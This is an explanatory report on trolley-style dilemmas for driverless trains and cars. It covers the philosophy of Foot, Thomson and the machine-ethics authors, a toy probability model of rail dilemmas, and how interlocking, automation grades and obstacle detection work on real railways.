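# Driverless vehicles and split-second life-or-death decisions: trolley-style dilemmas on rail and road

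## The runaway trolley and the terms needed to discuss it

A trolley case is a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it to where it will kill fewer. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1967, mostly to test moral principles and with no real vehicle in mind. A second audience took up the cases when software began to take over running trains and cars. In 2006 Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit, writing on machine ethics (the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots), used the trolley case to describe choices that driverless systems might face. A driverless system is a vehicle or network that runs without a human operating it from moment to moment, whether or not people supervise from elsewhere. People still disagree about how well the comparison holds, and much of the disagreement depends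 on easily missed details of the original cases.

### The tram driver and the judge

The British philosopher Philippa Foot wrote about trams in a paper on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Catholic moralists used the doctrine of double effect to permit some operations that kill a fetus and condemn others. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot tested whether the doctrine explains our judgments by applying it to a pair of cases.

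In one case, rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, a tram is running away and its driver has no choice except which of two narrow tracks it takes. There are five workmen on the first track and a single workman on the second, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. In both cases, one man's death would save five people, yet Foot took it as plain that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled if the judge framed an innocent man.

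The doctrine of double effect explains the contrast by a difference in intention. In Jeremy Bentham's terms, which Foot borrowed, a person directly intends his ends and the means he chooses, and obliquely intends whatever else he foresees will follow. The driver intends the workman's death only obliquely. If the workman survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would have no reason to kill him. The judge would have a reason to kill his victim if the man survived, because his plan requires the death.

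Foot had once found this conclusive, but cases like the following counted against it. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. That patient's death is of no use to anyone and is not part of the plan, so double effect should treat the case like the tram driver's, but Foot thought it was more like the judge's.

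Foot's own explanation distinguishes negative duties to refrain from harming people, such as by killing or robbing them, from positive duties to aid them. She counted acts of charity that nobody could strictly demand as positive duties too. The tram driver has negative duties to the five and to the one. He cannot keep both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a negative duty to the innocent man but only a positive duty to rescue the hostages. The duty not to injure is generally stricter, so the judge may not kill the man, and for the same reason the hospital may not make its gas.

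When all the conflicting duties are positive, Foot again favored the larger group. If one patient needs a whole supply of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of it each, she thought the five should have it. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in a reply that appeared directly after Foot's essay. She asked which of the five could complain that the drug was owed to him if the doctor gave it all to the one. She accepted that saving more people is a perfectly good reason to act, but denied that someone who acts for a different reason has wronged anybody. The claim that a rescuer must always save the greater number was therefore contested from the beginning.

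### The bystander and the footbridge

Foot's explanation works only because the man making the choice is driving the tram. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson saw that one could change who chooses and keep the rest of the case the same. Hallvard Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem* that she gave the choice to an innocent passenger in a 1976 paper. Thomson (1985), in her own paper titled *The Trolley Problem*, then replaced the passenger with someone who has no connection with the vehicle. The brakes have failed, the driver has fainted, and a person out for a stroll is standing next to the switch (the movable rails, called points on a railway, that send a train onto one track or another).

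The bystander must choose between killing one man by throwing the switch and letting five die by leaving it alone. Like the judge, she faces a conflict between a negative duty not to kill and a positive duty to give aid, so Foot's reasoning implies that she should not throw the switch. Thomson thought that she may. If Thomson is right, the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die is false as it stands, and something else must explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients. Thomson called this puzzle about the two verdicts the "trolley problem", although many people now use the term for the single scene at the fork.

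Her footbridge case keeps the same numbers but changes how the one person would be killed. The agent stands on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, whose body would stop the trolley if he fell in front of it. Everyone Thomson asked said pushing him would be wrong. Her 1985 explanation had two parts. First, the bystander at the switch redirects an existing threat toward fewer people, whereas the surgeon creates a new threat to someone who was safe. Second, turning the switch does not in itself wrong anyone. If the trolley somehow missed the workman, he would have no grievance about the switch being turned, whereas the man on the bridge would have a grievance about being shoved even if he landed unhurt.

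Another possible explanation is that pushing uses the man as a tool and switching does not. Thomson challenged this with a variant in which the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would hit the five from the other side if the lone workman's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs the workman there, as the surgeon needs the visitor, but Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference. The loop also poses a difficulty for double effect, because the collision with the workman is part of how the five survive.

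In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. Her argument, which Robert Shaver (2011) sets out and rejects in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, starts from a case where the bystander could also turn the trolley onto herself. Morality does not require her to sacrifice her own life, but if she is unwilling to, she cannot decently sacrifice a stranger's. Thomson concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the stranger even when she cannot turn it onto herself. Shaver replies that this confuses a person's character with the rightness of her act. Someone too selfish to suffer a blackened toenail to save five people should still blacken somebody else's toenail rather than let the five die.

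That reply seems right about the inference, but it does not show that turning the trolley is permissible. Thomson held both before and after her reversal that the driver must turn the trolley, and this point is more useful for vehicles.

### Who is acting

Frances Kamm (2024) compares the two lines of inquiry to a detective's questions about who caused a death and how. The footbridge case concerns how the death is caused, while the difference between driver and bystander concerns who causes it. That difference matters most when a machine is in control.

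Thomson named two things that set the driver apart. The trolley company has charged him with the safety of his passengers and of anyone else the trolley might hit. And if he fails to turn, he drives into the five and so kills them, even though he does it by "just sitting there, doing nothing". Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh write more generally in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that the distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the one between action and inaction, at least on the usual reading of cases like the actor who spoils a performance by not turning up.

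By this test a driverless car resembles the driver. Its software is already steering and setting the speed, so if it holds its course and hits somebody, it has driven the car into them. Woollard and colleagues discuss a case of Kamm's with five people on each track. A bystander must leave the switch alone, since she would otherwise be killing five instead of letting five die. On Foot's account a driver has no such reason to prefer the track he is on, because he kills five either way. The bystander's excuse of having left things as they were therefore does not apply to a car that stays in its lane, though there may be other good reasons for staying in lane.

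A control system that runs a train is that train's driver. When the same system sets points in front of a runaway it never operated (a runaway is a train or group of cars moving without effective brakes or control), it is closer to the bystander, although the railway installed it to look after everyone on the line. Alison McIntyre, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, observes that the person at the switch has no special duty to the five or to the one, and asks what a vehicle owes to its occupants, to other drivers and to people on the pavement. A machine may not owe anybody anything, in which case the duties fall on the people who build and operate it, who then take the driver's position.

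The standard scales of automation record how much of the driver's job a human still does. For trains the scale is the Grade of Automation, or GoA:

- GoA0: a driver runs the train on sight, with no automatic protection.
- GoA1: a driver runs it, and equipment intervenes if he goes too fast or passes a stop signal.
- GoA2: the train runs and stops itself between stations, with a driver in the cab to start it and to deal with trouble.
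- GoA3: nobody drives, but an attendant rides on board.
- GoA4: the train runs with no staff on board.

Cars have a scale of six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body:

- Level 0: a human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or a moment of emergency braking from the car.
- Level 1: the car helps with either steering or speed.
- Level 2: it handles both while the human watches the road.
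- Level 3: it drives itself under set conditions, and the human must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: it drives itself under set conditions and can bring itself to safety without human help.
- Level 5: it does this wherever a human could drive.

The numbers on the two scales are not equivalent. A GoA2 train still has someone in the cab, and the human in a Level 2 car is still the driver in Foot's sense, even when barely touching the controls. At GoA4, and at Level 4 and above, nobody on board has to be the driver in that sense.

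### What a trolley case stipulates

Critics of trolley cases often have in mind a whole style of reasoning, which Lillehammer describes well. It relies mainly on three stipulations: there are a few actors, they have a few possible actions, and everyone treats the outcomes as settled.

The trolley is certain to kill whoever is on the track it takes. Foot knew this certainty was artificial, and remarked that a real driver could almost never be sure that the lone workman would die. She excluded the doubt on purpose. If the workman might escape and the judge's victim could not, the odds alone might explain why we judge the cases differently, and we would learn nothing about intention by comparing them. She also thought that medicine, her real subject, sometimes does offer such certainty.

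Reintroducing uncertainty into the trolley case takes more than assigning a probability to each death. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, in a chapter of the volume that Lillehammer edited, argue that imposing a risk on someone already harms him, and that innocent people have a right against it which other considerations can override. McIntyre points to a difficulty for double effect. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient does not intend the patient's death, but does intend to expose him to the risk of the operation, because the plan is to replace a higher risk with a lower one. Double effect may therefore classify a risk as intended even when it classifies the resulting death as only foreseen.

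The options are also fixed. In Thomson's version, the brakes do not work, the sides of the valley are too steep for the five to climb, and the man on the spur cannot get clear in time. Each detail rules out a way to avoid the deaths that a real driver would try first. The list of options can greatly affect the verdict. In Thomson's 2008 argument, adding one choice was enough to make her reconsider her verdict on the other two.

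Finally, the case leaves out any history, such as who last inspected the failed brakes. Thomson considered cases with a history added, and only some of these additions changed her verdict. In one, the surgeon's five patients are dying because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not take the visitor's organs. In another, the side track has been out of use for ten years, and the mayor has invited a convalescent to lunch there with a guarantee that no trolley will ever come. Thomson thought it plain that the mayor, if he is the one standing by the switch, may not turn the trolley, and she was surprised that some people disagreed. In her view, who set the trolley rolling made no difference to whether one may redirect it, but a promise to the person on the other track could.

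The term "trolley-style dilemma" is broader than "trolley case". It covers any real or imagined situation in which every option open to a vehicle or its controller endangers someone, and different options endanger different people. Death need not be certain, and the situation can have any number of options and any prior history. A car that can stop in time is not in such a dilemma. Neither is a car that can only hit the same pedestrian faster or slower, because the right choice is then obvious.

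### Deciding now and deciding in advance

To state the defense of the driver's choice carefully, Thomson had to add the words "here and now". Under her principle, a person who must either do something here and now that kills five, or do something else here and now that kills one, should choose the second, other things being equal. The rule does not apply to the careless surgeon, because he has already done the act that kills his five patients. Thomson argued that the present tense matters because someone about to act has to ask which of the alternatives now open he may choose, and the surgeon's alternatives no longer include what he did last autumn.

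Unlike the person deciding where to send the trolley, an engineer who writes a rule for a driverless car decides before anyone is in danger. Suppose the rule tells the car to brake hard and stay in its lane when it cannot avoid a collision. The rule will govern every emergency that a whole fleet meets over years, with different people in each, so it distributes chances of harm among people whom nobody can yet identify. The engineer also has more options, since she can prevent some emergencies altogether by lowering the car's speed near crossings or fitting a better sensor. When the car brakes years later, it calculates in a fraction of a second, but it applies priorities that were set in advance. This is true even if the software has no explicit instruction about whom to hit and only weighs one danger against another, because someone chose the weights or the method that produced them.

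Some arguments about the trolley suit this earlier moment better than the later one. William FitzPatrick, writing in the same volume as Nelkin and Rickless, defends the bystander by appeal to reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces, which is close to the question a rule-writer has to answer. When Thomson considered her workmen, she was unpersuaded by the further claim that people who use the roads or work on the tracks have agreed to such norms. She pointed out that nobody asks the workmen, when they sign on, to consent to being run down to save five others. She also thought it would be just as permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley if the six people were young children.

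## Why Allen, Wallach and Smit expected complexity to produce dilemmas

In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit put the trolley case to the engineers who read the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. They described Foot's driver at the fork and asked readers what they would do in his place, and then what a computer would do. Allen and Wallach came to the subject from philosophy and bioethics, while Smit was a consultant who built decision-making software. All three thought engineers would need an answer fairly soon, because computers had begun to drive trains.

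### The argument from driverless trains

The argument takes up only a few sentences of the article. It has four steps:

1. Driverless trains are spreading from airports to more complicated systems, such as those of London, Paris and Copenhagen.
2. As a rail network becomes more complex, dilemmas like the trolley case become likelier.
3. The trains now running are "ethically oblivious".
4. Designers should therefore ask whether their software can and should represent the ethical side of a choice.

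London is a poor example of the first step. The article describes only one London line, the Central line, where computers drove the trains through the stations while a human driver stayed in the cab, which corresponds only to GoA2.

Allen and colleagues devote one sentence to the second step and give no figures. To illustrate it, they ask how a system should compute where to steer an out-of-control train. If the system had information that five railroad workers were on one track and a child was on the other, would we want it to take this into account? In Foot's case, the lone man was a workman like the other five, so the two tracks differed only in the number of people on them. A child has no job that brings her onto a railway and has most of her life ahead of her. Many people think such facts matter, and a system that only counted people would ignore them.

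The example assumes that the system knows who is on each track, which is much more than knowing that something is there. It also assumes that someone or something can still choose the track of a runaway train. That requires moving the points in time, and the interlocking (the safety system that prevents settings of points and signals that could bring trains into conflict) restricts when anyone can move them.

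"Ethically oblivious" in the third step means that the software contains no explicit representation of anything moral, though it can still have values built into it. Allen and colleagues credit Helen Nissenbaum and other ethicists of technology with showing engineers that they build values into their products without noticing. For example, programming a train to brake hard for any obstacle puts the safety of whoever is ahead above the comfort of standing passengers.

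The fourth step only raises a question. Elsewhere in the article, Allen, Wallach and Smit call the design of moral machines "necessary and inevitable", but the train argument alone can't support that claim. If a railway's designers know that a runaway train might reach a fork with people on both branches, they can decide beforehand what should happen and write a fixed rule, or decide that the event is too rare to need one.

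A sidebar on skeptics of driverless trains gives trust as another reason to care. The London Underground first tested such trains in April 1964. Rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted the safety claims, so London Transport left human drivers to take the trains through stations. Four decades later, engineers insisted that automatic trains were safer than human drivers, and planners in Paris said the only remaining problems were political. Allen and colleagues allowed that passengers' faith in human flexibility might be "human hubris". They quoted Morten Sondergaard, head of safety at the Copenhagen Metro, who thought automatic trains were more flexible when something goes wrong because the operator can change timetables quickly.

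Rescheduling trains after a disruption is very different from deciding what to do about people on the track, and Allen, Wallach and Smit seem to have recognized this. They expected a good safety record to persuade some doubters, but they were sure most passengers would still believe that no program could handle some crises and that these needed human judgment, sometimes ethical judgment. They cited no survey to support this. If they were right, passengers' beliefs support keeping a human supervisor at least as much as writing ethical software.

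### Complicated tracks and complicated software

Allen and colleagues make two separate claims about complexity. The first, in their train argument, is that a denser network with more trains creates more occasions for conflict. The second, later in the article, is about software. Hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, design the separate parts of a modern machine. Because the design is modular, there may be no person or group who fully understands how the parts will interact or respond to a flow of new inputs. Engineers commonly find that they cannot predict what their own system will do in a new situation.

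Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a shuttle on a single track might have software that nobody fully understands, and a large junction might run on a program simple enough for one engineer to check line by line.

They also call for different remedies. If the problem is a fork with people on both branches, designers can foresee it and set the priorities in advance. Only the claim about software gives a reason for the machine to assess its options itself, since designers can't write a rule for a situation they didn't foresee. The trolley case is a poor example of such a situation, because by 2006 philosophers had been describing it for almost forty years.

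A better example in the article is Allen's credit card. He drove from Texas to California and did not try to use one of his cards until he was near the Pacific. The card company's computer detected a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases leading there, and flagged his account. The rule was sensible, but it flagged a legitimate trip. Allen telephoned the company, and an employee listened to his story and removed the flag. He lost some time at a gas station. Allen, Wallach and Smit ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation in the same way. A runaway train might leave no time for a telephone call.

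### Whether more tracks mean more dilemmas

The claim about networks can be tested with a toy model, which is this report's own and does not come from Allen and colleagues. Suppose that a runaway train can still reach *b* tracks, where *b* is at least 2, and that each track has people on it with probability *p*, independently of the others. If any track is clear, the train should go there. A dilemma arises only when all of them are occupied, which has probability *p*^*b*.

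| Tracks the runaway can reach | Chance that none is clear, if each is occupied half the time | Chance that none is clear, if each is occupied nine-tenths of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

At a given level of traffic, then, extra tracks make a dilemma less likely, which is the opposite of what the article predicts. The exception is the first fork. On a line with no branches, a runaway may well kill people, but there is no dilemma because nobody has a choice to make. Adding one branch raises the chance of a dilemma from zero to *p*², but it also makes the railway safer, because it lowers the chance of hitting anybody from *p* to *p*². If each track is occupied half the time, a runaway hits someone half the time without the branch and a quarter of the time with it, when both tracks are occupied and someone has to choose between them.

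The number of dilemmas in a year also depends on the number of runaways. With *r* runaways a year, the expected number of dilemmas is *r* × *p*^*b*. When *p* is 0.5, going from two tracks to four cuts the chance that a runaway produces a dilemma to a quarter of what it was, so runaways would have to become more than four times as common before dilemmas increased. More traffic could also cancel the benefit, because four tracks each occupied about 71 percent of the time carry the same chance of a dilemma as two tracks each occupied 50 percent of the time. Extra tracks help much less on a crowded network. When *p* is 0.9, about 23 percent more runaways would cancel the benefit of going from two tracks to four.

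Railways often add tracks because traffic has grown, so Allen and colleagues may still be right that large networks see more dilemmas in total. But crowding and the number of trains would then be causing the dilemmas, while a complicated layout would make them less common.

The assumption that tracks fill up independently is the weakest part of the model. If a station is busy half the time, with each track occupied with probability 0.9, and quiet the other half, with probability 0.1, each track is still occupied half the time on average. But the chance that four tracks are all occupied is about 0.33, five times the figure in the table. Extra tracks still help, since the chance with two tracks would be 0.41. This is true however the tracks are correlated, as long as building new ones doesn't make the old ones busier, because four tracks can't all be occupied unless the first two are.

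A runaway also loses options as it moves. Suppose it comes to one set of points and then, on either branch, to another, so that it can reach four tracks in all. Once it has passed the first points, it can reach only two. If the controller has to choose the first branch before knowing where anybody is, the chance of finding no clear track (with *p* at 0.5) is 0.25, the same as if there were only two tracks. A larger network therefore helps only if the controller learns early enough where the people are.

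Finally, the model treats an empty track as safe, even though it may lead to a curve that the train is going too fast to take. In 2003, railway staff diverted a runaway at Commerce, California, and it derailed among houses.

### Ethical subroutines and bounded morality

Allen and colleagues wanted machines to have "ethical subroutines", a phrase from *Star Trek*. These are parts of a program that assess whether the available options are morally acceptable. A machine that used them successfully would be an artificial moral agent, one that acts as if it were a moral agent, whether or not it is. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but thought engineers could proceed without settling the question.

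Allen, Wallach and Smit argued that complicated autonomous machines need more than ordinary product safety. A system that causes harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, though its designers may be at fault. But in a complicated machine, that blamelessness gives too little protection to the people it might hurt. To minimize harm, the system has to recognize that its actions could be harmful and choose among them accordingly.

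Allen, Wallach and Smit expected engineers to treat ethics as another set of constraints on a program. A constraint can be specific, like obeying posted speed limits, or abstract, like never causing harm to a human being. It can also be hard, meaning the program may never violate it, or soft, meaning the program may stretch it to serve other goals. Ethicists make a similar distinction between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which hold unless something outweighs them.

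The article does not apply these constraints to its own example. Applied there as a hard constraint, the ban on harming a human being rules out both the track with the five workers and the track with the child, and leaves the program with no permitted choice. As a soft constraint, it allows either track, and the program needs some way to compare the two violations. If everyone counts equally, the program sends the train toward the child, because that harms one person instead of five. If the designers count a child as more than five adults, it sends the train toward the workers. The speed limit doesn't help the program choose, since the runaway train is probably already exceeding it. In a trolley-style dilemma, deciding how to compare the harms settles nearly all of the moral question. Allen and colleagues say that this approach would need "the right formulas for resolving conflicts", but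 they don't propose any.

They call the result of such a design "bounded morality". The machine would behave inoffensively as long as every situation it met fitted the general constraints its designers had predicted. This is a serious limitation given their claim that software designers often fail to predict what will happen. An ethical subroutine could also make the whole system harder to predict, because it adds a module that depends on others for information about where the people are and what the brakes can do.

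Allen, Wallach and Smit saw other approaches besides constraints. Philosophers might encode a whole ethical theory and have the program use it to rank its options. But theories often recommend incompatible actions or none, and a program that tried to work out all the consequences of an action would never finish. Psychologists might prefer to train a machine much as children learn right from wrong, although they noted in the article that this process is not very reliable even with children. They were also unsure whether a machine could make good moral decisions without anything like emotions.

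There was also no agreed way to tell whether a machine had succeeded. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had earlier considered a moral version of the Turing test. A judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did in morally significant situations, with all identifying details removed, and the machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that matching human conduct might be too low a standard.

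Allen, Wallach and Smit leave open other questions that matter more for trains. They do not settle whose values a machine should have, who should answer for the harm it does, or whether engineers should wait to build anything until that is decided. They also ask whether a machine should hand over to a human controller when all its options might hurt someone, and whether a machine that did so would be autonomous enough. On a railway, handing over is useless if there is only a split second to act, but quite sensible if a runaway train has miles to go. Allen and colleagues conceded that if artificial moral agents turned out to have clear limits, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more. Five years later, in *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) still considered machines that could follow moral principles a remote prospect.

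### From trains to cars

Wallach and Allen reused much of the article in their book *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in November 2008, dated 2009. In the introduction, which they posted on their blog that October (Wallach and Allen 2008), they base their argument on the claim about software. They say that systems of the time were approaching a level of complexity at which they themselves must make moral decisions.

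They illustrate this with an imaginary disaster on July 23, 2012. A bank's trading program manipulates its own customers and drives up the price of oil. Power grid software responds by favoring coal, a coal-fired generator explodes, and half the East Coast loses power. Airport security software treats the blackout as a possible terrorist attack. In the confusion, two planes collide, killing 157 people on board, and a robotic gun on the Mexican border kills three more in their car. Each program does roughly what it was designed to do, and the deaths result from how the programs interact. The story involves no driverless train or car, and nobody in it has to choose between two groups of people.

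The trolley seems to have had a smaller role in Wallach and Allen's book, *Moral Machines*, than in the article. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Allen use trolley cases to show how complex human responses to ethical questions are. Their real case of software acting too fast for anyone to intervene is the American power blackout of 2003, when control systems at power plants began shutdown procedures on their own.

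Wallach returned to the trolley in a 2009 magazine essay, *The Challenge of Moral Machines*. He replaces the driver with a signalman at a switch, and asks what a computer that could switch the train should do. This moves the machine from the driver's place towards the bystander's. Wallach says only that it is "not unlikely" that a computer will someday face such a challenge, and he no longer ties the likelihood to the complexity of the network. He thought computers were most likely to hurt large numbers of people through power grids, financial networks and weapons. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson included the original article, *Why Machine Ethics?*, in a 2011 collection. That version still opened with trains, but "more complicated situations" had become "more complicated rail networks".

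Other writers moved the example to the road. Hölzer, of the Institute for Ethics in Technology in Hamburg, cites a 2023 review of research that applied ethical theories to the decisions of self-driving vehicles, which dated the first such publication to 2014. Later authors read the older work as though it had been about cars. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, count *Moral Machines* as an example of "Trolley Optimism", the view that designers should decide what is right in a trolley case and program a car to do the same in a similar accident. That classification is doubtful, because the Notre Dame reviewer quotes Wallach and Allen's conclusion that applying ethical theories from the top down is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", and a car about to crash has to decide in real time.

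The argument about rail networks does not transfer directly to cars. A car is not limited to a few tracks joined by points, and adding junctions to a street network does not obviously worsen a car's options in the last second before a crash. The dispute about cars has mostly been over whether such dilemmas will happen and whether they are worth studying. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument". On the other side, an abstract on the Living Library's page *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* describes trolley stories as extreme outliers and says there is little need to teach machines ethics at all. van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, criticise the larger project of building such agents. Two of the reasons they set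 out to examine, preventing harm and securing public trust, were among those that Allen and colleagues gave in 2006.

The Notre Dame review contains the reply that bears most directly on trains. The reviewer points out that elevators are robot trains too, and that they have no trolley problems because their enclosed, vertical tracks "physically exclude the problem". The reviewer complains that Wallach and Allen were so interested in autonomy that they neglected simpler protections, such as keeping machines away from most people or giving a responsible person secure control over them.

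In the toy model, an elevator has only one shaft, so there is never a choice of track, and there is hardly ever anyone in the shaft. A metro with branches still has a choice of track, but keeping people off the tracks would be enough to make dilemmas very rare. If each track independently had people on it one time in a hundred, both tracks would be occupied for one in ten thousand runaway trains reaching a fork.

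Wallach and Allen had considered something similar and dismissed it. In another blog post of October 2008, they listed six strategies for limiting harm from autonomous machines. The first was to keep the machines in "stupid situations", where designers can predict the consequences of everything they do. Wallach and Allen rated its chance of success as extremely low, because customers and governments want machines that can do many different things. That judgment is reasonable for computers in general but less convincing for railways, since a railway company can put a wall around its line. The wall would protect the child better than the five workers, though, because railways deliberately let maintenance crews onto the track. They also run trains full of passengers on the same tracks.

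## How a driverless railway sets routes, brakes and detects people

The points determine which branch a train takes, so as a rule neither a driver in the cab nor driving software can choose between two branches. Trams are a partial exception, because many tram drivers can set points from the cab, much as Foot imagined. On a metro or a main line, the choice between five workers and a child that Allen, Wallach and Smit described would fall to whoever or whatever controls the points.

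Removing the driver changes how a railway watches the track ahead, but not how it chooses a train's route. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office of Rail and Road on trains with no staff on board, includes an international table of who does what at each Grade of Automation (GoA). Technical systems ensure a safe route at every grade from GoA1, where trains still have drivers, while staff are responsible for avoiding people and obstacles until GoA3.

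### From the timetable to the points

On a modern railway, a train gets its route in roughly these steps:

1. Software in the control center works through the timetable and requests a route for each train. A human signaller can also request one.
2. The interlocking checks that the track is clear and that no other train has a conflicting route.
3. The interlocking moves the points, confirms that they have reached the right position and locks them.
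4. It then changes the signal to green, or sends the train a movement authority, which is permission to go as far as a stated place.
5. Train protection equipment on board applies the brakes if the train goes too fast or is about to run past that place.
6. Within these limits, a driver or the driving software controls the speed and stops at stations.

The equipment that sets the route has hardly any information about people. It detects trains with track circuits, which pass a current through the rails, or with counters that register passing axles. A child on the line affects neither. But if workers have arranged protection, staff will have blocked their track, and the interlocking will not set a route onto it. In the 2006 example, the system might well have a record of the block on the workers' track but none of the child. The ordinary safeguards would therefore tend to protect the workers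 without comparing five lives with one.

Railway engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and interlocking has to meet the highest, SIL-4. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska (2022), in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, note that current standards forbid AI-based components in anything above SIL-1. An ethical subroutine that applied a fixed rule about where to send a runaway train could still qualify for use in the interlocking, but one that had learned its priorities from examples could not. They propose leaving the interlocking as it is and confining AI to separate parts of the train. Others have suggested trains that negotiate their own way across a network, but Haxthausen and colleagues think these have the least chance of ever being certified.

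### When points can move ahead of a train

Points take only a few seconds to move, but the interlocking restricts when they can move. It locks them while a train is on them, because a carriage could derail if they moved after its front wheels had crossed but before its back wheels had. It also locks all the points on a route it has granted to an approaching train.

Canceling the route does not release the points at once. If a signaller turns a signal back to red when a train is too close to stop, and the points beyond it could move immediately, the train might arrive while they were halfway across. *Quick Release of Approach Locking*, an engineering paper from Transport for New South Wales, explains the safeguard. The points stay locked until the train has had enough time to stop or the equipment confirms that the train is no longer approaching the signal.

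Approach locking is designed for trains that can brake. If the points stayed locked for two minutes, a runaway at 80 km/h would cover almost 2.7 km before anyone could move them, and might already have passed them. So a runaway that already has a route will often follow it. The controller has more freedom if the runaway never had a route, for example because it rolled out of a siding or has been passing red signals. In that case the points ahead may not be locked, and the controller can then move them until the runaway is nearly there.

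Railways therefore rarely have to choose a track in a split second. A controller may have minutes to decide where to send a distant runaway train. Software could decide faster, but it would need a rule for choosing and a way to find out who was on each branch.

### Choices built into the track

When railways lay track, they often decide where a runaway will go. Trap points at the exit of a siding normally lead to a short dead end or onto bare ground. They close only when the interlocking sets a route out, so a wagon that rolls away comes off the rails before it reaches the main line. A derail also does this, using a metal block that lifts the wheels off the rail. The railroad installed derails after the runaway that ended at Commerce in 2003.

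Flank protection does something similar with ordinary points. While one train has a route through a junction, the interlocking sets the points on the neighboring line to lead away from it, so that a vehicle overrunning there will miss the train. Network Rail's *Signalling Principles Handbook* (2022), which applies to most of Britain's main lines, tells designers to decide whether a layout needs flank protection based on the local risk. An overlap is a stretch of track beyond a red signal that the interlocking keeps clear in case a train stops late. Network Rail uses overlaps to reduce the risk that the late-stopping train will hit another train that is authorized to be there.

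Trap points settle a trolley-style dilemma in advance. They derail a runaway to protect the people on a passing train, which endangers anyone riding on the runaway or standing where it leaves the rails. This is easy to justify when the runaway is an empty wagon from a siding and the passing train may carry hundreds of people, but harder when passenger trains also use the siding. Transport for NSW engineers had arrangements to keep trains from reaching such points (known there as catch points) at high speed, because the derailment could itself be serious. These arrangements interfered with normal running, so the engineers looked for less disruptive ones.

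Such judgments can also go out of date. Steep British lines used to have points that derailed the back of a train if it broke away and rolled downhill. These points date from the days of loosely coupled wagons. A modern train that breaks in two brakes automatically, so the practice now is to remove them.

### Closed lines and open lines

Most unattended passenger trains run on metros that keep people off the track with tunnels, fences and doors along the platform edge. These measures let the railway treat a person on the track as a breach of the rules and stop the service. Glasgow has fitted platform barriers as part of a program to make its Subway capable of running unattended trains.

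The Office of Rail and Road takes this approach. Workers must not routinely be near unattended trains, and if safety requires them to be there, unattended running should normally stop. It must also stop when the railway knows or has good reason to suspect that someone is trespassing. Controllers should get an alert whenever someone uses an official access point to the track. If a railway follows these rules, Allen and colleagues' five workers will not be on a line where driverless trains are running. A runaway train could still reach them from somewhere the rules do not cover.

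Copenhagen is converting a more open railway, its suburban S-bane, which is separate from the driverless metro that Allen and colleagues wrote about. Siemens Mobility's *Driverless train operations* (2024) describes contracts worth about 270 million euros to bring all 170 km of the network to GoA4 in five phases, starting in 2030 and finishing by 2033. RailMarket's *Siemens Mobility will fully automate Copenhagen's S-bane network by 2033* adds that the F line will be converted first, and driverless trains will then share the network with the existing GoA2 trains until 2038.

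By February 2026, DSB, the Danish state railway, had also signed a contract for 226 driverless trains. According to Siemens Mobility's *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen* (2026), the first will be ready for service in 2032 and the last will arrive by 2040. If that schedule holds, "full automation" by 2033 probably refers to the signalling, because many of the trains will not have arrived by then. The S-bane's first automated running is still four years away.

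Siemens and its partner Stadler call the S-bane the world's largest open railway with GoA4 operation. That can be true only among passenger railways, because Haxthausen and colleagues report that the mining company Rio Tinto has run unmanned freight trains over a 1,500 km network since 2019. The S-bane is a harder test of driverless operation because its trains run near city crowds and Rio Tinto's don't.

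### From the sensor to the brake

On an open line, the train has to detect people for itself. A Dutch trial in 2025 tested a complete system for this on a public railway. In *Results of automatically stabling a train and bringing a train to the station in GoA4*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) describe 49 autonomous runs between June and September on the 8 km line from Hengelo to Enschede. The converted passenger train covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, among ordinary traffic and over three level crossings. It carried no passengers, and a safety driver on board could take over, so the trial tested GoA4 equipment but not unstaffed operation.

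The system went from image to brake as follows:

1. A pair of cameras took an image, and a neural network looked in it for people, trains, road vehicles and the buffer stops at the end of a track.
2. The software estimated how far away each object was and how close to the rails.
3. A second program decided what to do. Anything on the track or within half a meter of it required a stop, and anything up to 1.5 meters away required a lower speed.
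4. An adapter compared this with the signals and passed on whichever limit was stricter. A person on the track thus had the same effect as a red signal at that spot.
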